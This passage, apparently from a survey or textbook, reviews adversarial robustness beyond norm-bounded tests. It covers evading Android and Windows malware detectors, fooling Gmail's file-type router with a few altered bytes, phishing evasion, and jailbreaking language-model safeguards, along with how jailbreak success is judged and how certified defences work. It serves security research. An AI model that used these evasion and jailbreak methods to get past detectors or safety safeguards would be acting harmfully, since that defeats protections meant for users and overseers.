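Goodfellow and colleagues hoped that a solution to the norm-bounded problem would work more widely. By 2018, according to Gilmer and colleagues, the best solutions simply trained on the measure itself and didn't seem to generalise to other threat models. They cite Sharma and Chen, who showed that Madry and colleagues' MNIST model wasn't robust to small changes in other norms.

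Robustness to ℓ∞ changes guarantees very little robustness to ℓ2 or ℓ1 changes. No single value can change by more than the ℓ2 size of the whole change, so a model that is robust to ℓ∞ changes of 8/255 is also robust to ℓ2 changes of 8/255, or about 0.031. The usual ℓ2 budget is 0.5, about 16 times as large. The same guarantee holds in ℓ1, where the usual budget of 12 is about 380 times the guaranteed size. Any further robustness in these norms depends on what the model happened to learn, and only testing can reveal it.

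*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, tests ten models from RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ leaderboard against attacks in other norms. Robust accuracy was 12.3 points lower on average across norms than in ℓ∞ alone, and 23.5 points lower in the worst norm. The worst norm was ℓ1 for all four models with detailed results.

The study's design doesn't support treating these numbers as measurements. The drop in accuracy from one norm to another depends on the budget in each, since a large enough budget would reduce any model's accuracy to zero. Talluri lists five budgets for ℓ∞, five for ℓ2 and four for ℓ1, from 1 to 10, but doesn't state which ones produced the two figures. The abstract also reports a gap of 23.5 points between average and worst-case robustness, but the results give 11.2.

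The choice of attacks is a smaller problem. Talluri used only two attacks in ℓ2 and one in ℓ1, but any errors these attacks missed would make the reported fall too small. The results are consistent with Scionis and colleagues' warning about sparse changes, but they don't show how much weaker ℓ∞ models are in ℓ1.

### Training for more than one kind of change

One response is to train against several norms at once. Talluri writes the aim as minimising

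$$\max_{p}\ \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{adv}}(f,x,y;\varepsilon_p)$$

To train a model against several norms at once, the program attacks each training image in every norm p, with a budget ε_p for each, and trains on the attack that causes the largest error. Maini and colleagues (2020) merged these attacks into one that, at each step, moves in the direction of whichever norm increases the error most. They reported that the resulting model correctly classified just under half of CIFAR-10 test images when the attacker could choose among ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞.

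This makes the model harder to attack within three norm balls, but a rotated image or one with a patch usually lies outside all of them. Talluri also summarises *MultiRobustBench* (2023), in which Dai and colleagues tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each. Accuracy under the worst attack was lower than random guessing would give, even for models whose average accuracy across attacks had improved.

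Training against one norm is still more common than training against several. Of the 30 robust models that Scionis and colleagues collected in 2026, 22 were trained against ℓ∞ changes and only one, by Maini and colleagues, against three norms. Under ℓ2 attacks, that model and a leading ℓ∞ model swap places in the ranking at budgets above the usual 0.5.

Another response is to replace the pixel norm with a distance closer to human judgement. LPIPS, the best-known example, compares the activity that two images produce inside a neural network. Laidlaw and colleagues (2020) trained models against changes that were small by such a measure, then tested them on five other kinds of attack that they had not been trained on, including spatial distortion and recolouring. When the attacker could use any of the five, these models were more than twice as accurate as the next best. Their robustness transferred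 much better than that of the ℓ∞-trained models in Engstrom and colleagues' experiments.

Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) write in *Keep It Real* that LPIPS and similar measures correlate poorly with human perception, and that measuring perceived differences directly remains a hard problem. An attacker can look for images that these measures place far apart but people consider alike, just as they can with pixel distances.

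Their own experiments also show how strong the habit of norm-bounded testing is. They study a defence that compresses and reconstructs each image before classification, to try to remove the attacker's changes while keeping what people would notice. With one compressor, a ResNet-50 classifier kept 21.18% accuracy on ImageNet under attack when the reconstructions looked realistic and 8.60% when they looked less realistic. The attacks stayed within an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, so the comparison doesn't measure how well realistic reconstruction would work against a patch or a shift.

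ImageNet-UA (for "unforeseen adversaries") tests models on attacks that their developers didn't train against. It alters ImageNet photographs with effects such as simulated snow and elastic distortion, and adjusts each effect to cause as many errors as possible. On this benchmark, models trained against ℓp changes did better than undefended ones, but even the better models failed on most of the altered images. Norm-bounded training can therefore help against quite different attacks, although the models still make far too many errors to stop an attacker who can try several images.

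Such a benchmark measures transfer only while its attacks are unfamiliar to developers. Once the attacks are public, developers can train on snow and elastic distortion, as Engstrom and colleagues trained on rotations, and a higher score may then reflect that training. Testers therefore have to keep inventing new attacks to measure how a model handles unfamiliar ones.

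## Malware, phishing and network traffic, where the input must still work

Any grid of colour values is a valid image, but most strings of bytes aren't working programs, so a malware author has to change a file without breaking it. The detector usually examines a list of numbers computed from the file. A norm-bounded test changes those numbers directly, so it may create lists that no working program could produce.

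### From an app to a feature vector

DREBIN detects Android malware without running the app. It records which components the app contains, such as the permissions it requests, the web addresses in its code and the screens it can display. Each possible component is one feature, with the value 1 if it is present and 0 if it isn't. Like the toy spam filter, DREBIN is a linear classifier. It adds up the weights of the components it finds and flags the app as malware if the total is above zero.

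Pierazzi and colleagues write this step as a feature mapping,

$$\varphi:\mathcal{Z}\to\mathcal{X}\subseteq\mathbb{R}^n,\qquad \varphi(z)=x$$

Here z is a real object in the problem space 𝒵, such as an app, and x = φ(z) is its vector of n numbers in the feature space 𝒳. An attack in feature space finds a change δ for which the detector classifies x + δ as harmless. The attacker then needs an app z′ that still works, is still malicious, and satisfies φ(z′) = x + δ.

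A DREBIN feature vector usually can't be mapped back to a specific app. Many apps share the same vector because DREBIN records only whether a component is present, not what the app does with it. Other vectors match no app, such as one that includes a screen but omits components the screen needs.

Attacks on images mostly avoid this difficulty because an attacker with white-box access can trace how the score depends on each pixel and set the pixels accordingly. An Android component is either present or absent, so the attacker can't follow a gradient from the score back to the code. The attacker has to change the app itself, recompute its features and check the new score. The gradient in feature space can suggest which components to add, but the attacker still has to supply the code for them.

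### Four constraints on one app

Pierazzi and colleagues ask attack designers to state four things, which an example can illustrate. A torch app also secretly sends text messages to a premium-rate number, and its author wants DREBIN to classify it as benign.

The available transformations are the changes the malware author can make. Pierazzi and colleagues built an attack that copies pieces of code from harmless apps into the malicious one and removes nothing. The malware author could also do the reverse and move the malicious code into a harmless app, but the researchers didn't test this because they had no dataset that marked which lines were malicious.

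To preserve semantics, the torch app must still send the messages. No general procedure can decide whether two programs always behave alike, so designers normally rely on tests. Pierazzi and colleagues instead arranged for the copied code never to run, so the app's behaviour doesn't change. They also installed and started each altered app on a simulated phone, which they call a smoke test because it can't exercise every part of an app.

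An app is plausible if an analyst inspecting it would take it for an ordinary one. Copying whole working pieces from real apps helps, because isolated commands that serve no purpose look odd. In early trials, Pierazzi and colleagues added too many permissions, which would have made a torch app look suspicious, so they limited the permissions they added.

An attack is robust to preprocessing if it survives the changes the defender makes to the app before classifying it. An earlier attack by Grosse and others added single lines to the manifest, the file in which an app declares its permissions and components. Pierazzi and colleagues point out that a defender could undo this attack by detecting and removing permissions the app never uses. The code they copied for their own attack had to survive tools that remove code that can't run.

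In the image attacks that Pierazzi and colleagues compare with theirs, a limit on the norm of the change replaces two of these constraints by keeping the image in its original class and keeping people from noticing the change. The limit serves neither purpose for the torch app, where a small change can break the payload and a large one can leave it intact.

### Side effects

Copied code usually changes other features besides the one the attacker wanted. Suppose the torch app scores 2.2 and the attacker wants to add a settings screen, which is common in harmless apps and has a weight of −1.5 (both numbers are invented). The screen's code also saves preferences, opens web pages and contains the address of a help site.

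| Component in the copied code | Weight | Added to the torch app | Added to a second app that already saves preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings screen (wanted) | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Saves preferences | −0.7 | −0.7 | 0 |
| Opens web pages | +0.4 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| Help site's address | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Total change | | −2.4 | −1.7 |

The torch app's score falls from 2.2 to −0.2, so DREBIN classifies it as benign. If the second app also starts at 2.2, the same code lowers its score only to 0.5, and DREBIN still flags it.

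Pierazzi and colleagues call the unplanned changes side-effect features and write them as η, so the altered app's vector is x + δ + η. Some pieces of code taken from harmless apps made an app look more malicious overall, so the program discarded them. It estimated the side effects of the remaining pieces in advance by inserting each one into a nearly empty app.

### The test on 170,000 apps

The dataset contained 152,632 harmless and 17,625 malicious apps from 2017 and 2018. Pierazzi and colleagues used 66% of it to train two detectors, DREBIN and a hardened version called Sec-SVM that limits the size of every weight. If an app scores 2.2 and no weight can exceed 0.25, for example, the attacker has to add at least nine components instead of one or two. The attacker knew everything about both detectors.

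Pierazzi and colleagues attacked only malware that the detector had caught in its original form. The low-confidence version of the test stopped as soon as the app's score crossed the detector's decision boundary, while the high-confidence version continued until the app scored like a typical harmless one.

| Detector | Version of the attack | Malware caught before the attack | Share the tool could alter | Share of altered apps that evaded |
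|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | low confidence | 5,330 | 89.5% | 100% |
| DREBIN | high confidence | 5,330 | 85.0% | 100% |
| Sec-SVM | low confidence | 4,108 | 80.4% | 100% |
| Sec-SVM | high confidence | 4,108 | 73.3% | 100% |

The 100% success rate excludes apps on which the code-copying tool crashed. If those count as failures, the attack succeeded on 73% to 90% of the malware. Pierazzi and colleagues attribute the crashes to bugs in a research prototype, so a criminal with better software might succeed more often. Altering an app usually took less than 100 seconds and never more than about 33 minutes.

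Sec-SVM did force the attacker to change more features, on average more than 50 of the 10,000 left after feature selection. Grosse and others had capped their attack at 20 features, and a test with that cap would have made Sec-SVM look much safer than it was. The extra features took little effort to add, because one piece of copied code adds several. On measures such as size and complexity, most altered apps stayed within the normal range for harmless apps, and those that evaded Sec-SVM differed little from those that evaded DREBIN. Pierazzi and colleagues conclude that counting changed features overestimates how well Sec-SVM resists attack.

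Hardening also made detection worse on unaltered malware. Of the 5,952 malicious apps in the test set, DREBIN missed 622, while the hardened detector, Sec-SVM, missed 1,844, about three times as many. The comparison is rough, since the two detectors may also have differed in how many harmless apps they flagged, and Pierazzi and colleagues trace part of Sec-SVM's lower detection rate to how they trained it.

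A defender could instead use a monotonic classifier, in which adding a component can never lower the score. Adding harmless code is then useless, as adding ordinary words was against Filter B. Pierazzi and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Incer and others of such a detector for Windows malware, in which detection fell by 13% on average and false alarms were high. They also suspect that an attacker could still succeed by moving a small amount of malicious code into a harmless app.

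### Can unrealistic examples train a realistic defence?

Training a detector on norm-bounded attacks might protect it against realistic ones, even if the norm-bounded attacks produce impossible programs. This would save time, because realistic attacks are slow. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, measured 0.002 seconds to make one altered malware vector with projected gradient descent (PGD) and 45.3 seconds to make one altered malware file that still worked. At those rates, 1,500 examples would take three seconds with PGD and about 19 hours with the realistic attack.

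They compared the two kinds of training in three areas. In text classification, the realistic attacks replaced words with synonyms, and the unrealistic one inserted typos. A spell checker filtered out 87.4% of the successful typo attacks but only 7.31% of the successful synonym attacks.

The second area was the detection of botnets, which are groups of hijacked computers that an attacker controls remotely. The detectors looked for botnets in summaries of network traffic. The realistic attack, FENCE, adjusted related features together, so changing the number of packets, for example, also changed the number of bytes. PGD ignored these relationships, and none of its altered vectors satisfied them.

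For Windows malware, the realistic attack was AIMED, which changes the file itself and runs each variant in an isolated environment to check that it still works. The unrealistic attacks included PGD and MoEvA2. MoEvA2 is a search that preserves known relationships between features but can't guarantee that a matching file exists.

The table gives each model's accuracy under a realistic attack.

| Task | Realistic attack | No special training | Trained on unrealistic examples | Trained on realistic examples |
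|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | synonyms | 5.49% | 9.34% | 17.72% |
| Offensive tweets | synonyms | 11.56% | 19.20% | 43.21% |
| News topics | synonyms | 16.07% | 17.29% | 26.14% |
| Neris botnet | FENCE | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Rbot botnet | FENCE | 84.85% | 100% | 100% |
| Virut botnet | FENCE | 70.84% | 100% | 100% |
| Windows malware | AIMED | 76.25% | 76.83% (PGD) | 95.24% |

Training on unrealistic examples gave complete protection in the botnet tests, partial protection for text and almost none for malware. Training on MoEvA2's examples made the malware detector slightly worse, at 75.75%. Dyrmishi and colleagues also raised the number of unrealistic malware examples from 1,500 to 6,000 and trained the text models for up to four times as long, but neither change improved the results.

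### Why the answer differs

Dyrmishi and colleagues attribute the differences to the directions in which the two kinds of attack move an input. They compared these directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two changes point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The average was between 0.88 and 0.97 for the botnets, but only 0.39 for malware.

In the Neris data, both botnet attacks also changed the number of bytes sent from port 443 more than any other feature. Port 443 normally carries encrypted web traffic. A model that stops relying on that number when PGD changes it will also be harder for FENCE to fool.

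Another reason is that FENCE was itself a norm-bounded attack, limited by ℓ2 distance. During training, Dyrmishi and colleagues gave FENCE and PGD the same budget of 12, so FENCE's realistic changes were a subset of those PGD could make, which favours norm-bounded training. They also didn't send any altered traffic over a network, because they knew of no attack on botnet detectors that worked on real traffic.

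The malware attacks had much less in common. PGD changed nearly all of the 24,222 features by small amounts. MoEvA2 changed only the features that record how often each byte value occurs, probably because the constraints on them were easy to satisfy. AIMED also changed many features that record which Windows functions a program uses.

AIMED's changes were also far larger. Dyrmishi and colleagues divided the size of each change by the distance from the original file to the nearest correctly classified harmless one. The average was 42.26 for AIMED and 0.02 for PGD. The exact ratio is unreliable, because the same table also pairs an average of 0.02 with a standard deviation of 629, which is impossible for a measure that can't be negative and a sample of this size. PGD had another disadvantage. The detector was a random forest, which has no gradient to follow, so the researchers had to run PGD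 on a neural network trained for the same task and use the results to retrain the forest.

Results for text fell in between. Typing errors and synonyms moved sentences in similar directions and by similar amounts in the model's internal representation, but the synonym attacks covered a wider region. Training on typing errors did not cover much of that region.

Tong and colleagues had studied the same problem in detectors of malicious PDF files. They found that training on feature-space attacks was effective for detectors that examine a file's content but had limited effect for those that examine its structure. Protection improved for both kinds when the simulated attacks left conserved features unchanged. Without that restriction, some of the training examples are files that no longer work as attacks.

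This is consistent with the result for MoEvA2, whose examples all obeyed the known constraints and still didn't help, because a valid vector can be very different from what an attacker would produce. MoEvA2 altered byte frequencies, while AIMED altered other features. Ruling out impossible changes helps only if the search still covers the changes attackers make.

Training on realistic attacks may protect a model only against the attack it was trained on. The 95.24% for malware comes from a detector trained and tested on AIMED. Tong and colleagues found that feature-space training protected against a wider range of realistic attacks than training against a single realistic attack. Protection did carry over in Dyrmishi and colleagues' text experiments, where training on one synonym attack raised accuracy on film reviews under a different synonym attack from 12.22% to 27.51%.

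### What real phishers do

All of these attacks came from researchers. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms involving AI, for evidence of similar attacks by criminals. They found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or the use of gradients.

Apruzzese and colleagues asked a cybersecurity company for data from its commercial phishing detector, which uses deep learning. In July 2022 alone, roughly 9,000 web pages fell close to the detector's decision boundary and needed an expert's judgement. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers examined a small subset of the rest by hand and found simple tricks that people have known for decades. The website for *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* has screenshots of 100 evasive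 pages.

Most of the detector's failures came from changes that Apruzzese and colleagues call "natural", which its developers couldn't have predicted. A norm-bounded test covers inputs close to known examples, so it would show little about how the detector handles pages unlike any of them.

The sample, however, contains only pages on which the detector was unsure. A skilled attacker would try to make the detector confidently wrong, as Biggio and colleagues did with PDF files, and such pages wouldn't have reached the experts. Despite their paper's title, Apruzzese and colleagues write that attackers may compute gradients, and they call for forensic methods that could reveal it.

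A 2021 contest supports the view that expertise can replace optimisation. Competitors tried to get phishing pages past a detector whose workings they couldn't see, using as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. However, the third-placed team was the first to submit and the winners were the last. For a criminal whose pages will soon be blocked, the faster method may be better even though it takes more queries.

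Real systems also give attackers less access and feedback than most experiments do. Facebook's spam detection, another of the paper's case studies, has four layers that combine machine learning with other methods. The first layers are meant to stop attacks at scale, including those that depend on many queries, and few events reach the last layer, where deep learning is most useful. The system's response is delayed and reflects several layers, so a spammer may not learn which layer caught the message, or even that a model was involved.

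Few studies of adversarial machine learning account for the attacker's money and time. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on the subject among the 1,549 that four leading security conferences published from 2019 to 2021. Only three of the 88 stated a cost in money, and none counted the attacker's working time. Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan (2022) had argued that a realistic attack on a phishing detector must be economically viable as well as physically possible, which requires a detailed analysis of the particular threat.

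### Whether the page still deceives people

A phishing page that evades the detector helps the attacker only if it also convinces someone to enter a password. Yuan, Hao and colleagues note in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* that both academic work and real pages show that phishing detectors can be evaded.

One user study tested whether phishing pages that had evaded a real detection system also deceived people. Some well-made pages deceived most participants, including IT experts, but most participants easily recognised others as phishing. The detector's failure rate therefore overstates how many attacks succeed. Still, a page can both evade the detector and deceive people, and a company with limited staff could give such pages priority.

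We can't identify these phishing pages by the size of a change, because readers compare a page with their memory of the real site, not with an earlier version of the fake.

### Thirteen bytes in Gmail

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) reports that small, calculated changes were useful against Gmail's scanner for malicious attachments. Most of the researchers worked at Google.

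Running every thorough scan on every attachment would be too slow. Gmail first checks a file for known signs of malware. If it finds none, software that includes a neural network called Magika identifies the file type and sends the file to a specialised scanner, such as one for PDFs. An attacker who makes Magika mistake a PDF for another type can get it sent to the wrong scanner, and so avoid the harder task of fooling the PDF scanner.

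Google had published Magika, and Gmail was using the same version, so an attacker could obtain the exact model and calculate its gradients. Magika also reads only 1,536 bytes of a file, 512 each from the beginning, middle and end. Nasr and colleagues first tested attacks without requiring that the altered files still open, and changing five bytes made Magika misidentify 90% of them.

Nasr and colleagues then limited the changes to bytes that the program opening the file ignores, such as those in comments. For seven common file types, including PDFs and Word documents, the attack succeeded in 90% of cases with 13 changed bytes, and always succeeded with more. Thirteen bytes is 0.8% of what Magika reads, which they consider in line with other adversarial attacks, though it is a far smaller share of a file of several megabytes.

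Nasr and colleagues use the number of changed bytes as a rough measure of difficulty and as a way to compare defences, but they don't treat it as a natural limit on the attacker. A file with 1,000 changed bytes is just as malicious if it still works, and nobody looking at a web page can tell how many bytes of its hidden comments have changed.

Getting through Gmail also took more than fooling Magika. The full demonstration used one malicious PDF that popular antivirus programs already failed to detect. Nasr and colleagues had to remove ".pdf" from its name, because Gmail otherwise appeared to send it to the PDF scanner without relying on Magika. They also had to get past older tools that identify file types by fixed rules. The altered file then reached a second account they controlled and opened normally on a computer running Ubuntu Linux. On other systems, the recipient might have to restore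 the file's extension, which makes the attack less useful. They had Gmail's permission and sent no malware to other users.

### Defending the file router

Nasr and colleagues wanted a defence strong enough that Magika would no longer be the weakest part of the system, even if some attacks still worked. Their first idea was to keep the production model secret and publish a separately trained copy. An attacker who changed ten bytes to fool one copy fooled the other only 35% of the time. But attackers could raise the success rate again by training several copies of their own and looking for changes that fooled all of them.

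They also tried adversarial training, the usual method for norm-bounded robustness, with a budget of 5, 10 or 15 changed bytes. It helped within the budget, but attacks that exceeded it soon succeeded almost every time. Larger budgets also reduced accuracy on ordinary files, from 99% without adversarial training to 97% at 10 bytes and below 90% at 15. An attacker who can change thousands of bytes without breaking a file can easily exceed any of these budgets.

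The defence scrambles the bytes with a secret key before the model reads them. It uses one round of AES, a standard encryption method that normally has at least ten. With more rounds, the model could no longer recognise file types well. The attacker can still train substitute models but has to guess the key. Even with 512 substitutes, changing 50 bytes succeeded only 20% of the time. The defence added less than a microsecond of delay per file.

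Google put this defence into Gmail. Anyone who obtained the key and the model could still attack it directly, and an attacker able to make many queries could search for errors without them. Changing many bytes at random also still caused some misclassifications. The defence doesn't guarantee correct classification within any norm ball, but it makes one route into the system harder by removing the advantage that the published model had given attackers.

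### Network intrusion detection

A network intrusion detection system watches traffic for signs of an attack. Unlike someone with a copy of Magika, an intruder normally doesn't have the deployed model, and such systems aren't designed to answer outsiders' queries, as *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* argued in May 2026.

The features also depend heavily on one another. If a detector records the number of connections, the bytes per connection and the total bytes, the total must equal the product of the other two. A gradient attack that raises only the total produces values that no real traffic could have. According to the 2026 paper, most defences against gradient attacks therefore use a lot of resources for little benefit in this field.

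*Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) adds that earlier reviews of such attacks overlooked how modern models change over time. If a company regularly retrains its detector on new traffic, an intruder who can evade one version may have to start again with the next.

These arguments depend more on limits on the attacker's access than on any strength in the models. Dyrmishi and colleagues' detector for the Neris botnet, without special training, caught none of the altered traffic when the attacker could use its gradients and respected the constraints. A defender can lose the protection of secrecy by publishing the model it uses, as Google's file router shows. Selling an intrusion detector with the model inside would also weaken that protection, because intruders could buy a copy and test their traffic in private.

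## Language-model safeguards, where no natural norm bounds the attacker

Developers train large language models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help making weapons, and many add classifiers that screen the prompt or the reply. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to produce the forbidden content anyway. It is a kind of evasion, but the payload is in the model's answer. The attacker can therefore write any prompt that gets a useful answer, whereas a malware author has to keep a file working while disguising it.

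### Errors that depend on the input, and errors that don't

Rando and colleagues explain why research on images needed a limit on the distance between the original and altered images. If someone swaps a photograph of a cat for one of a dog, a classifier that answers "dog" is correct, because a label is right or wrong only relative to the image. The limit keeps the correct label fixed. But a language model that gives instructions for making a weapon has failed whatever the prompt was, so the tester needs no original prompt to compare with.

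If f(x) is the model's output on input x, y(x) is the correct label and H is the set of harmful answers, the two kinds of error are

$$f(x)\neq y(x)\qquad\text{and}\qquad f(x)\in H$$

The second condition doesn't contain y(x), so every possible prompt is a fair test, not only those close to a labelled example.

Text classifiers can make the first kind of error too. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, study a classifier that labels financial sentences as positive or negative. An attacker has to reword a sentence without changing its meaning, because a new meaning could change the correct label. No ℓp norm captures this constraint, so they measure distance with a second language model, which turns each sentence into a vector and places similar sentences close together. For each sentence, they calculate a number λ such that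 a rewording that moves the second model's vector by at most η moves the classifier's vector by at most about η√λ. If λ = 4 and η = 0.1, the limit is about 0.2, so a sentence 0.3 from the decision boundary keeps its label. This approximation holds only near the original sentence and depends on how well the second model's distances reflect meaning. The method also requires an original sentence to measure from, and a jailbreak doesn't need to start from one.

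An attacker who has downloaded a language model may well also alter it, and won't mind if it gets worse at other tasks. Researchers exclude such changes when they study image classifiers, because anyone who could retrain a classifier could trivially make it fail. Some prompts that produce harmful text reveal no weakness in the model. For example, a user who pastes in harmful text and asks the model to repeat it has learned nothing. Rando and colleagues note that researchers have no agreed standard for which prompts count as successful attacks.

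### Judging success from free text

An attack on an image classifier can be checked automatically by comparing two labels, but checking an attack on a language model requires a person or a program to read the answer. Early studies searched answers for fixed phrases. Most now use another language model as the judge, which Rando and colleagues call circular because that model has to interpret harm, which is left undefined. Many judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, even if it is harmless. A defence that filters answers with a model similar to the judge can score almost perfectly because both models miss the same harmful answers.

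*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared judges with the majority votes of human labellers on 596 answers. Precision is the share of flagged answers that people also considered harmful, and recall is the share of harmful answers that the judge flagged. Recall divided by precision is the ratio of flagged answers to harmful ones.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Flagged per 100 harmful answers |
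|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained for the task | 0.835 | 0.974 | 117 |
| General model with the lowest recall | 0.81 to 0.94 | 0.06 | 6 to 7 |
| General model with the highest recall | 0.81 to 0.94 | 0.65 | 69 to 80 |

The choice of judge could therefore change a reported success rate more than tenfold with no change in the attack or the defence.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes a larger study on harder cases. Its researchers ran five common attacks on four open models, kept the answers that one automated judge scored as harmful, and had people rate 6,642 of them. The paper reports that people considered 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless, but the percentages printed beside these counts are swapped. If the counts are right, the first judge was wrong on 78% of these answers. On a subset split evenly between harmful and harmless answers, four other judges did only slightly better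 than chance on average. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after correction for the judge's precision.

The sample leaves out most of the plain refusals, which judges presumably handle well, so the judges' accuracy on all answers would be higher. But the flagged answers determine the reported success rate. Combining judges doesn't solve the problem, because on some requests nearly all of them agreed on the wrong verdict.

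Even the human ratings don't fully measure evasion. Raters scored whether the model complied, so they could count instructions as harmful even if following them wouldn't achieve the attacker's goal. Rando and colleagues add that people without expert knowledge also struggle to tell whether dangerous instructions would work.

Success is easier to check in a prompt injection, where someone plants instructions in material that a model reads on another person's behalf. If the instructions make the model send an unauthorised email, a program can check for that email. The attack is still unbounded, though, because the attacker can write anything.

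### Weak searches and changing systems

Attacks on images can follow the slope of the model's error, but text consists of tokens (words or pieces of words), with no gradual path from one to the next. The number of possible prompts also grows exponentially with their length. In early 2025, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues wrote in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that automated attacks often failed even against undefended models and that skilled people did better.

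An attacker who can replace an image with any other should always fool an image classifier, so if the attack fails with an unlimited budget, something is wrong with the test. Schwinn and colleagues point out that testers can't rely on this check for language models, since even an attacker with no limits might fail without a lot of manual work. A low success rate may therefore mean that the defence is strong or that the search for attacks was weak. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) defeated 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. The success rate was above 90% for most of the defences, although most of the original evaluations had reported rates near zero.

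Companies update many leading models without announcing it, so a second laboratory can't be sure it is testing the same system as the first. If the judge is a commercial model, it can change too. *A Coin Flip for Safety* excluded commercial models partly for this reason, and partly because submitting harmful requests often led to account suspensions. Those suspensions are part of the defence a real attacker faces, and a test on a downloaded model leaves them out.

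Schwinn and colleagues raise another problem with combined scores. Some benchmarks count reproducing copyrighted text as a security failure, even though some developers never trained their models to avoid it. Those models get lower robustness scores for something they do even without an attack. The researchers recommend testing each kind of harm separately.

### The case for smaller problems

Rando and colleagues discuss four objections to their pessimism. One is that the field has finally moved on from artificial exercises to real security. They accept that showing a real system can be attacked is valuable when the potential harm is clear. But they think research aimed at scientific understanding should use small, formal problems, as the work on norm balls did, because researchers can then compare methods and measure progress. They also argue that a field that can't solve carefully limited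 problems is unlikely to solve broader ones.

The argument about measurement is stronger than the one about difficulty. Solving a limited problem isn't necessarily a step towards solving the real one, as Filter B and the tests on rotated images showed. A limited problem for language models would need its own evidence that progress on it carries over to the real one.

Another objection is that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image errors, because a language model only has to avoid certain outputs in every context, while an image classifier has to label guacamole as guacamole without ever giving that label to a cat. Rando and colleagues reply that the same knowledge can be expressed in many ways, so it is hard to define what a model must never output or to check that it never does. A model can also satisfy the rule by refusing everything. Once it has to answer legitimate questions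 on related subjects, the correct response depends on the prompt, just as the correct label depends on the image.

Some researchers and companies argue that layers of safeguards can make failures rare enough. Rando and colleagues agree that such layers have protected users, but warn that complicated and secret systems are hard to test rigorously. Secrecy about one component doesn't have to prevent testing, though. The defence of Gmail's file router relied on a secret key, and its designers could still measure how well attackers did without the key.

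The last objection is that newer models are harder to attack. Rando and colleagues think this may be true of average attacks, but see little improvement against the worst ones. They write that most models can still produce harmful answers under attack.

### Certificates for limited changes to text

One way to restore a bound is to assume that the attacker starts with a recognisably harmful request and adds a limited amount of text. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues proposed a defence based on this assumption, erase-and-check, in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023). It deletes tokens from the end of a prompt one at a time, up to a maximum of d, runs a safety filter on every shortened version, and blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of them. An attacker who adds at most d tokens to the end of a request can't avoid this check, because one of the shortened versions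 is the original request.

The certificate guarantees that the filter's accuracy on unaltered harmful requests also holds for all the lengthened ones. With Llama 2 as the filter and d = 20, the defence certifiably detected 92% of harmful requests and correctly passed 97% of safe ones. It gives no guarantee against attacks that make a safe prompt look harmful, since users have little reason to get their own requests refused. The certificate is therefore closer to measuring evasion resistance than an ordinary robustness test is.

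The number of checks rises steeply if the added tokens can be anywhere in the prompt. A limit of d = 20 tokens requires 21 checks when they can only be at the end, whereas there are more than 5 × 10²⁰ ways to delete exactly 20 tokens from anywhere in a 100-token prompt. The certificate doesn't cover attackers who add more than d tokens, reword the request itself, or, like the spammer with no original message, write a new request that the filter doesn't recognise.

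Randomized smoothing can cover substitutions as well as additions. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) replace random tokens instead of adding Gaussian noise, and average a safety detector's verdicts over many copies of a prompt. They calculate how low that average could fall if an attacker changed a given number of tokens. In the worst case, the detector flags the copies that the altered prompt is least likely to produce, so the calculation counts these first until it reaches the known share of flagged copies, as in a knapsack problem. If the resulting average is still above the threshold, the detector's verdict is certified.

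The average certified radius was 2.02 token substitutions for a detector based on GPT-4o. It was 6.41 for one based on Llama-3-8B, in an easier setting where the attacker could change only a section added at the end. These guarantees cover only a few changed tokens, but an attacker can rewrite the whole prompt.

Other certificates require stronger assumptions. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) holds the structural part of the prompt fixed and limits the number of tokens the attacker can change in the rest, so its guarantee does not cover an attacker who can change the structure. The certificate for SmoothLLM, an earlier defence that randomly alters characters, assumes a jailbreak always fails once enough characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that attack success declines gradually, and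 replaced the assumption with a probability of failure estimated from known attacks. This is more realistic, but the estimate could be wrong for an attacker with a less fragile prompt.

### Bounds inside the model

A model turns a prompt into lists of numbers called hidden states, and researchers can measure distances between them. *Same Question, Different Words* (2025) describes latent adversarial training, in which a program searches for a change to a hidden state that has a bounded ℓp norm and makes a bad answer more likely. The program then trains the model to behave well despite that change. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) applied the method to language models with up to 7 billion parameters.

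The norm makes the training problem precise. But some points inside the ball may correspond to no real input, as with feature-space attacks on malware detectors, and a newly written prompt may produce a hidden state far outside the ball. The method also provides no certificate of robustness.

Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, tried to prove that a safety classifier flags a whole region of hidden states. They trained three classifiers to recognise harmful text, ran 10,000 toxic texts through each, and drew a box around the resulting hidden states. The classifier's last step is a weighted sum that it converts to a score between 0 and 1, so the lowest sum in the box is

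$$z_{\min}=\sum_i \min(w_i l_i,\;w_i u_i)+b$$

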